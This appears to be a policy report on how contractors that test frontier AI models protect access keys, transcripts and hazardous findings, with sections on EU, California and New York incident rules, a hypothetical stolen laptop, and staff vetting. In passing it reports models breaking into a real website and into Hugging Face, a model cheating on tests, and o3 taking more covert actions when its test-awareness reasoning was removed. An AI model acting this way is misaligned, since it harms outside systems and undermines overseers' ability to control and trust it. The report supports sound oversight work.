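# Information security and the handling of hazardous findings by contractors who test AI models

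## What testing contractors hold and what they must protect

Companies that build advanced AI models, called developers in this report, often bring in outside organisations to test a model before customers can use it. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. A testing contractor is an outside firm or nonprofit that does this work under an agreement, paid or unpaid. Some states have their own evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which are not contractors but face many of the same problems.

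Testing contractors hold access to models that the public can't use yet, records of those models' worst outputs, and knowledge of how their defences fail. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that evaluators' work might even produce AI systems riskier than the ones they started with. A contractor can therefore run an excellent test and still do harm afterwards by losing control of what it received or found.

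### Why developers use outside testers and lower the safeguards

A developer that checks its own product can miss things or see what it hopes to see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as a main reason for using outsiders and describes three ways the company uses them. Some run their own tests on early versions of a model. Others review OpenAI's methods and results without repeating the experiments. Subject specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it helped. Even the reviewers handle sensitive material. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI spent several weeks sharing with them records of test runs and details of how it had trained the models to be as dangerous as possible.

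Testers may need lowered safeguards to find out what a model can do. A commercial model refuses many harmful requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, block others. If a tester asks how to make a virus spread more easily and the model refuses, the tester learns that the refusal works for that wording, but not whether the model knows the answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals among the things that can push a test score below a model's real ability. That ability matters because users may later find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusals.

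Developers supply testers with a model that has reduced safeguards. This may be the ordinary model with its filters off, or a "helpful-only" model trained to answer any request, harmful or not. UK AISI asks for the version customers will get, a helpful-only version, safeguards that can be switched on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the tester's own examples). A contractor may therefore hold a more dangerous model than any customer will receive.

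### The kinds of contractor

According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tripled its staff in a year, assessed models for developers before release and licensed its tests to several of them. It keeps some question sets private, including one on human pathogens. It has also given developers lists of dangerous biological topics so they can filter those topics out of training data.

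Irregular is a cyber testing firm with offices in Israel and the United States. It has AI models attack software, either in simulated networks or on real products. Semafor reported that Irregular had run cyber tests on models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, so its security affects at least three developers.

METR is a general evaluator, best known for estimating how long a task a model can complete by itself, measured in human working time. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

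Some testers are individuals rather than organisations. OpenAI, for example, invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. No one outside the industry has a full list of contractors, because some developers don't name theirs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) gives Google DeepMind as an example.

### Access to the model

A contractor usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API). The contractor's software sends a prompt to the developer's servers and receives the output. The contractor itself holds a login credential, often a key that the software sends with each request. Anyone who steals the key can use the model as the contractor would, until the developer cancels the key.

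A competitor with an evaluator's key could study a product before its launch. A criminal could get help that the public version would refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises the case of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack, and a thief with an evaluator's key could do the same. What a state would gain depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems. It needs suitable tools and access, but not step-by-step human direction. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's capabilities.

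Keeping tests private may make a stolen key harder to spot. Testers don't want their questions exposed, so UK AISI seeks guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and OpenAI offers "zero-data retention" where a test needs it. But a developer that keeps no record of a contractor's prompts has less evidence with which to detect someone else using the contractor's key.

Contractors vary in how much they can see. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, partly to help define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

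| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read outputs and chains of thought, use helpful-only versions, switch filters on and off | System prompt (the model's standing instructions), dangerous topics in the training data, details of safeguards | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model, see the probability it gave each possible next word, see how filters score a request | Tool settings, detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | UK AISI's work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, with access to filter scores |
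| AL3 | Read and alter the model's internal states, test the filters separately | Full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on employee access | No outside test of a closed model as of January 2026 |

Helpful-only versions are at AL1, the lowest level. The levels track how much of a model's inner workings a tester can see, not how much damage a stolen login could do. A criminal who wants help with an attack could get much of it at AL1. AL2 and AL3 offer competitors and states a good deal more. For instance, the probabilities available at AL2 can reveal part of a model's design. A model computes them from an internal list of numbers of fixed length, and a tester who collects enough probabilities can work out that length, which is a clue to the model's size.

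The definitions aren't settled either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels but puts raw chains of thought at AL2, which would move METR's tests up a level. It also includes model weights in AL3, whereas Charnock and colleagues' list does not.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't revoke the copy. A competitor would avoid the cost of training, a criminal could train away any remaining safeguards, and a state could use the model at scale without anyone monitoring it.

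Contractors hardly ever seem to hold model weights. Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had yet piloted even AL3 access on a closed model, though they relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements. Brundage and colleagues describe access to model internals as very limited. According to the abstract of *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, developers will not grant such access because it risks exposing trade secrets. Even AL3 access does not require handing over the weights, since a developer can show a tester the model's internal states through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

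Testers are pushing for deeper access to models. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages where the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary prompt-and-answer access doesn't allow that kind of editing. If contractors get the access Apollo wants, they will have more to protect.

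### Transcripts, test questions and the developer's secrets

A transcript is the stored record of a test run, including the prompts, the outputs and any actions the model took. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts could reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. Criminals and states with weapons programmes would want that information. A competitor would care more about the raw chains of thought, which it could use to train its own model.

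Contractors own their private test questions, which are less useful once developers have seen them. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model on the answers, and the score would then mean very little. Because SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, one leak could spoil the same test for all of them. A state could use the questions to learn what evaluators check for and what they overlook. A criminal might learn from an expert's virology answer key, and could use a list of topics considered too dangerous for training data to decide what to study.

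Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), found that current and proposed methods for secure testing rarely consider the evaluator's privacy. Normally one side has to reveal its secret to the other. In API testing that side is the contractor, because its questions pass through the developer's servers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the evaluators never saw the weights and Google DeepMind never saw the questions.

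Contractors also hold the developer's confidential information, which OpenAI's sample contract terms define broadly enough to cover unreleased models, their outputs and the contractor's own work with them. If this information leaked, a competitor would learn about unreleased products and the methods behind them, and a criminal would learn how the filters work. At AL3, a state could also read the rules on which employees can access which systems, which would help in planning a break-in. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

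### Findings and information hazards

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as correct instructions for making a weapon. A hazardous finding is a test output or conclusion that could help someone cause serious harm or defeat a model's safeguards.

Many findings are not hazardous in this sense. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up, and it is hard to see how a criminal could use that. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra did produce hazardous findings. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown security flaws in the process. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* mentions one in a widely used database system, one in a common browser's JavaScript engine and one in an up-to-date mobile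 device. Irregular published the scores and a general description of the flaws but withheld the technical details because some of the flaws might still be present in systems that people use.

A competing developer would gain little from those details, but a criminal or an intelligence service could gain a lot, at least until the makers fix the software and users install the fixes. A universal jailbreak, such as the one UK AISI found for GPT-5.5, is a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It also loses its value once the developer blocks it. A sound method for making a pathogen more dangerous stays useful, so it needs protection for much longer.

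### Three kinds of failure

One way a contractor can fail is by letting someone use or copy a model without permission. The developer can cut off access if the thief has only a login, but not if the thief has the weights. A contractor can also leak a finding, such as a transcript, a jailbreak or a software flaw, to someone who could use it. This can happen even when the model itself is secure, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

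A test can also harm outsiders when no secret has escaped. OpenAI (2026) described a simulated exercise at Irregular that mistakenly had internet access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that unintended internet access led some models to take offensive actions in the real world. Strict control of logins and files would not have prevented this, because the fault was in how the test was isolated from the internet. A contractor's record on one kind of failure is therefore weak evidence about the others.

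### Four duties, and the question of small firms

Access control means giving each person and program only the access its task needs, a rule known as least privilege, and withdrawing that access when the task ends. UK AISI, for example, divides staff into groups with named lists and uses code names for each main developer and each prerelease test. Vetting means checking people before they get access. Storage means keeping transcripts, test questions and findings where only those who need them can read them, and deleting them once they are no longer needed. Breach notification means telling named parties, within a set time, that someone has compromised protected access or information.

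UK AISI could draw on government security experts to set up its security. A small nonprofit or start-up may have no full-time security staff, and one that triples its staff in a year has many new people to vet. It may also hold several developers' secrets at once, which makes it a more attractive target than its size suggests. However, a small contractor usually has a login rather than the model weights, and fewer of its people have access that could be compromised. Charnock and colleagues think that existing safeguards, many of them borrowed from other industries, can probably deal with the risks up to AL2. Hurel and colleagues, whose threat model includes stolen models and stolen credentials, consider the risks of outside access poorly mapped. It is unclear whether small testing firms are a weak point in the protection of advanced AI models or only look like one because they are small.

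## What contracts, codes and laws require, including breach notice

A contractor that loses a developer's secrets has usually broken a contract, but probably not any law written for AI. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, and each puts its duties on the company that trains the model. Those duties apply to a testing contractor only if the developer writes them into an agreement. Data protection law binds contractors directly, but it covers only personal data, which is rarely the most dangerous information a tester holds.

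### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, also makes the provider responsible for reporting, and neither passage creates a duty for outside evaluators.

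Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) defines a serious incident as one in which a model directly or indirectly causes death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under this definition, a leaked secret is not a serious incident until someone uses it and causes one of these harms.

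The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025. The AI Omnibus, a recent law that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change these powers.

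### The EU Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can comply by other means. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text of the relevant part, which its drafters assumed would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

Developers that sign the Code must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model before release. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", and an agreement to protect commercially confidential information if it needs to see any. This is the closest any of the AI laws comes to a security standard for testers, but it falls well short of one. The Code does not list the protocols, and its glossary defines "appropriate" as, roughly, suitable and necessary for the purpose.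 In practice, the developer decides whether a ten-person testing firm is secure enough. The Code makes allowances for small developers but not for small evaluators.

The Code lets a developer go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early for qualified ones, finds none, and allows for the extra uncertainty. A public call open for 20 business days is the Code's example of a sufficient search. If developers require more security than small firms can afford, there may be no outside test at all.

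The Code is much more specific about weights. Developers must keep a register of every device that stores them, encrypt them, and review who has access at least every six months. They must plan for attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Most testing contractors have only an API login, so this rule probably doesn't apply to them. The Code defines "insider threats" more broadly, to include hostile acts by anyone with access to an organisation's sensitive resources. That definition would cover a dishonest tester, but it doesn't extend the background checks beyond people with access to weights or the systems that control it.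 The only rule that applies to a transcript on a contractor's laptop is the one about "appropriate" protocols.

In some respects the Code protects evaluators more than it burdens them. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. Developers can delay publication of these evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, unless there is an exceptional need, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. This exception is the closest the Code comes to a rule on evaluators' hazardous findings.

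For serious incidents, the Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers must tell third parties about any direct reporting channels, so contractors may report too, but the Code doesn't require them to.

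The Code lists stolen weights under the five-day deadline, but it also gives precedence to the Act's definitions, so a developer could argue that a theft with no known victim is not yet a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents won't resolve this. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, a separate category with its own reporting rule, and not the Article 55 duty.

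### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines them as those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with less falls outside the law however capable it is. Fine-tuning a developer's model should not make a tester a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that the tester itself has used or intends to use.

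The law mentions outside testers in a few places without giving them duties. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but giving a third party access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties and their protection of unreleased weights from people inside or outside the company. The framework could affect contractors indirectly, because the state could penalise a large developer that promised in it to vet its testers and then didn't.

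Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
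- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The event must already be a critical safety incident, though, and the first three kinds all require that harm has occurred, so a theft that has not yet caused harm does not qualify, even if it might lead to deaths next week.

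New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions with a shorter deadline. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The amendment's text, on the New York State Senate website, has the same restriction on weight theft as California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet binding in December 2026. The new office will be able to add reporting requirements by regulation.

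| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Serious incident involving the model | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour notice if there is imminent danger |
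| Recipient | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or a safety agency for the 24-hour notice |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
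| Status in December 2026 | In force, with enforcement since August | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

If someone stole a model's weights and no one had yet been harmed, the EU Code would seem to call for a report within five days, but the two state laws would not require one.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump had signed an executive order aiming to override state AI laws. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The bills pending in December 2026 do not bind testers unless they pass, and they too appear to be aimed at developers.

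### What is public about the contracts

Most of the requirements therefore come from the contract, and very little of it is public. In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, described approaches that its members use or have considered. Under its principle of "security readiness", assessors should follow strict data-handling protocols, keep to confidentiality agreements and control access to what they receive, and they should show that they can do so before a developer gives them access. The developer should provide only the minimum information necessary. The Forum noted that prescribed standards did not yet exist, and its report sets no deadline for reporting a breach and no rule on deleting data after an assessment.

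Contract wording is harder to find, but in November 2025 OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. A supplier must hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and take all reasonably necessary steps to protect it, including procedures to minimise unauthorised use or disclosure. The supplier needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the excerpts set no time limit for OpenAI's answer. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a contractor can't freely tell outsiders what it has promised.

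Some of the wording suits commercial secrets better than dangerous information. In one published excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure unless the information is a trade secret, regardless of how much harm it could do. That may be long enough for a product plan, but not for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous. A lawyer might argue that such a method is OpenAI's trade secret, or another clause might cover it.

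The excerpts omit most of the terms needed to judge a contractor's security duties. OpenAI wrote that sensitive access requires "strict security measures" but did not list them. The excerpts contain no deadline for telling OpenAI about a breach, no duty to return or destroy data, no right for OpenAI to audit the contractor, and no rule on who pays for a leak. The full agreements may well contain all of these. Hurel and colleagues have proposed contract clauses for outside access. A voluntary standard such as AEF-1 could fill some gaps, but it would bind a contractor only if the contractor adopted it or a developer wrote it into the agreement.

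The missing liability terms may matter less for a small firm than for a large one. A ten-person nonprofit could not pay for the loss of a major developer's secrets even if the contract required it to. Audit rights and a short deadline for breach notice would probably do more good, because they help the developer find a problem in time to act.

### An example: a stolen laptop

In a hypothetical case, a ten-person firm in Berlin is testing an unreleased model for a large Californian developer that has signed the EU Code. One Monday in December 2026, a thief takes an employee's laptop from a train. The laptop holds 300 transcripts from a helpful-only version of the model. Some contain working attacks on unpatched hospital software, and a few contain correct advice on making a virus spread more easily. The firm cancels the employee's API key within the hour, but nobody knows whether the thief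 wanted the data or just the laptop.

Under the EU rules, the developer probably does not have to report the theft. Nobody has come to harm, so it is not a serious incident as the Act defines it. The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches doesn't apply either, since it covers breaches the model helped cause, and the model had no part in the theft. The theft best fits what the Code calls a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework, but it has no separate reporting deadline. The developer must also give the AI Office a full report on the model's risks, but not until it puts the model on the market.

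California law requires no report, because the thief has no model weights and nobody is hurt. New York's law is not yet in force, and it would not require a report even if the theft happened in January.

The firm itself might have a legal duty only under data protection law, depending on what else is in the files. For example, the transcripts might include the names and home addresses of freelance biologists who wrote some of the prompts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the firm only handles the data on the developer's behalf, it must tell the developer without undue delay, and the developer then notifies the authority. The controller must also tell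 the biologists if the risk to them is high. Good encryption will often make notification unnecessary. US state breach laws mostly cover narrower categories, such as Social Security and bank account numbers, so test transcripts would seldom trigger them.

In this example, the contract requires the contractor to notify the developer within 48 hours. The figure is invented, but a deadline of a few days would be ordinary for a supplier that handles sensitive data.

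| Rule | Does the theft require a report? | Who tells whom, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably not | If serious harm follows, the developer tells the AI Office within 2 to 15 days of learning of its model's role |
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody |
| GDPR | Only if it puts people's data at risk | The controller tells the data protection authority within 72 hours |
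| Contract with the assumed clause | Yes | The firm tells the developer by Wednesday |

Nobody has to tell any public body about a breach if the files contain no personal data, or if the firm had encrypted the disk well. The law can therefore require a report within three days when someone steals a list of home addresses, but not when someone steals a method for making a virus more contagious.

Suppose that in April an attacker uses one of the recorded exploits to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The EU deadlines now apply, with ten days to report the death and two days to report the disruption to the hospital if it was serious and irreversible. California and New York probably still require no report, because the attacker never accessed the weights and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

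Even the EU reporting period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. That depends on the firm's deadline for telling the developer, which is set in a private contract that outsiders can't read. The developer may have no copy of the transcripts, since the Code forbids it to store them without the firm's permission. If the firm didn't tell the developer about the laptop in December, the developer might never connect the attack with its model, and so would not report it to the AI Office.

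California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and New York's will too, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. But the theft isn't a critical safety incident, and the contract may prevent the firm from reporting it to a public body on its own initiative. One of OpenAI's excerpts allows disclosures that the law requires, but no law requires this one, so a firm that volunteered the details might be in breach. California bars developers from using contracts to silence employees who assess these risks and have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public. The definition doesn't make clear whether a contractor's staff count. The EU channel looks more promising. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an August 2026 article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a confidential whistleblowing tool for people who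 work with AI providers.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

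The AI Office has few staff for the amount it must oversee. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If the regulator learns of a developer's own incident this way, it is unlikely to hear about a smaller incident at a contractor, such as a missing laptop.

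Rules and contracts are evidence of what companies have promised and what regulators can demand, but poor evidence of what happens inside a testing firm. For example, nothing in the Code, the two state laws or the clauses OpenAI has published reveals whether the firm in Berlin encrypts its laptops.

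## Vetting and security clearance of testing staff

The EU Code's background checks probably don't apply to testers who have only a login, so whether a tester is vetted depends on the employer and the contract. A small testing firm usually can't use government security clearance systems unless it does government work.

### From employer checks to clearances

Vetting begins with checks that an employer can make itself. In the UK, anyone with access to government assets, including contractors, must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The employer confirms the person's identity, right to work and employment history, and checks for unspent criminal convictions (those the person must still disclose). BPSS is not a clearance. The UK government's *National security vetting* describes the clearances above it, which add checks that a private employer can't make, such as a search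 of Security Service (MI5) records.

The US has two main levels of security clearance for contractors, Secret and Top Secret. Applicants for either fill in a long questionnaire about their addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, finances and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether the applicant is eligible.

| Level | Main checks | Access it allows |
|---|---|---|
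| UK BPSS | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL information |
| UK Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | BPSS plus a questionnaire, spent convictions and MI5 records | Material of value to terrorists, some sensitive sites |
| UK Security Check (SC) | CTC checks plus credit and financial history | Regular access to SECRET, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET |
| UK Developed Vetting (DV) | SC checks plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET |
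| US Secret | Questionnaire, criminal, credit and other records | Secret |
| US Top Secret | The same, plus interviews with the applicant and people who know them | Top Secret |

According to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the official guide for applicants, an interview usually lasts about three hours. It covers money, drugs, foreign travel, general political views and hobbies. The interviewer is looking for anything someone could use to bribe or blackmail the applicant.

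Getting a clearance takes a long time. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported US averages for contractors' employees in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. A first Top Secret clearance took 243 days (20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide), and a Secret clearance took 197 days (117 of them to decide). An earlier ClearanceJobs report, *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026), gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, but it covered only the fastest 90% of cases, so comparing the two reports doesn't show how much slower the process has become. The official data may also be unreliable. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a trade blog post, cites a December 2025 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate. The UK guide gives applicants no exact timescales.

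### Sponsors and approved facilities

In the UK, a person can apply for a security clearance only if a sponsor confirms that their role needs it. For contractors, the sponsor is the organisation that owns the requirement. The clearance belongs to the sponsor, not the individual.

The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is meant for posts that give access to information of value to terrorists, and a transcript containing correct advice about pathogens seems to fit that description. But a government department decides which posts need a clearance, and a ten-person firm testing a model for a private developer may have nobody in government to make that decision, even if its files are dangerous.

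A firm that keeps classified material on its own premises also needs approval for the site, which the US and UK both call a facility clearance. In the US, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the firm, and the firm generally needs this approval before its employees can get clearances, even if they will only read classified material at another organisation's site. The authorities look at foreign ownership, and the firm must appoint a security officer. The UK, by contrast, clears individuals whose employers have no facility clearance, but it reviews them more often, every seven years instead of ten for SC and every five instead of ten for CTC.

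### What evaluators and developers ask for

UK AISI has published more about vetting its own staff than about vetting its contractors' staff. *Careers* states that vetting varies by role, that some roles need none, and that the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. A Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) or Security Check (SC) usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting (DV) at least ten. A July 2026 advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, was stricter. The successful candidate had to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) and SC, and should normally have lived in the UK for five years. UK AISI offered to sponsor the clearance.

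The vetting of UK AISI's contractors is harder to assess. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), a notice from UK AISI's parent department, sought a supplier for £950,000 of work on chemical and biological tests. The notice specifies no vetting level and refers bidders to documents on a procurement portal for the selection criteria. Those documents may well specify a level, since contractors with access to government assets need at least the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), but the notice alone doesn't show that anything higher was required.

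The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the standards agency NIST, whose *Careers at CAISSI* limits employment at the centre to US citizens but sets no rule for contractors' staff. The centre mainly leads unclassified evaluations, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified environments. Judging by how classified work generally operates, an outside expert who joined such a test would presumably need a clearance, but NIST has not published this as a condition for testers.

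Some outside bodies ask for Developed Vetting (DV), the highest ordinary level of UK security clearance. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, made eligibility for DV essential for an advertised AI security job that could include building testing environments and briefing government partners. For a similar post, it asked applicants for their current nationality, their nationality at birth and any other they hold.

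Developers have published little about who may test their models. OpenAI's job advert *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that manages clearances for OpenAI's own employees on classified government programmes, but it doesn't cover outside testers. Testers haven't published much more. SecureBio has published principles under which it withholds hazardous material from its reports, takes legal advice on export controls and may decline a test if protections against misuse are inadequate. The principles contain no rule on vetting its staff, although SecureBio may have one that it keeps private.

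### Export controls and foreign staff

A person can pass every background check and still be legally barred from seeing a test result, because US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Mondaq's *Understanding US Deemed Export Rules* explains that these "deemed exports" fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for technology with both civilian and military uses, and under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military technology.

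Lawfare applied US export rules to biological testing of AI models. If an American in a Manhattan office shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian colleague, that counts as an export to Canada, and a tester in Washington who sends results to a British citizen in Palo Alto is exporting to the UK. Permanent residents of the US don't count as foreign persons, and whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. The firm has to check the recipient's status and whether a licence is needed before anyone shares the material.

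Testing makes that harder because nobody knows in advance what the model will produce. Just Security argued that current models can probably generate technical information that both sets of rules control. Suppose a small firm employs a French virologist on a work visa. Even if the virologist's prompts are harmless, the model could respond with a controlled production method. An American colleague could screen every output first, but may not know enough virology to recognise controlled information.

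According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EAR also has a broader rule that restricts exports when the exporter has "knowledge" that an item will support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles. A high probability counts as knowledge, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out gets no protection.

Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* lists fundamental research as outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). This exemption generally covers research that its authors are free to publish. A contractor that has promised to keep its results secret may not qualify, so confidentiality that improves security can also make it harder to employ foreign staff.

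### Nuclear secrets created outside government

Nuclear weapons information has stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the data need not come from the government or from government research.

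Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that most secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born secret", even if a student works it out alone. The paper's main precedent is a 1979 case over an article that the journalist Howard Morland wrote for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had previously published together. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court settled the question.

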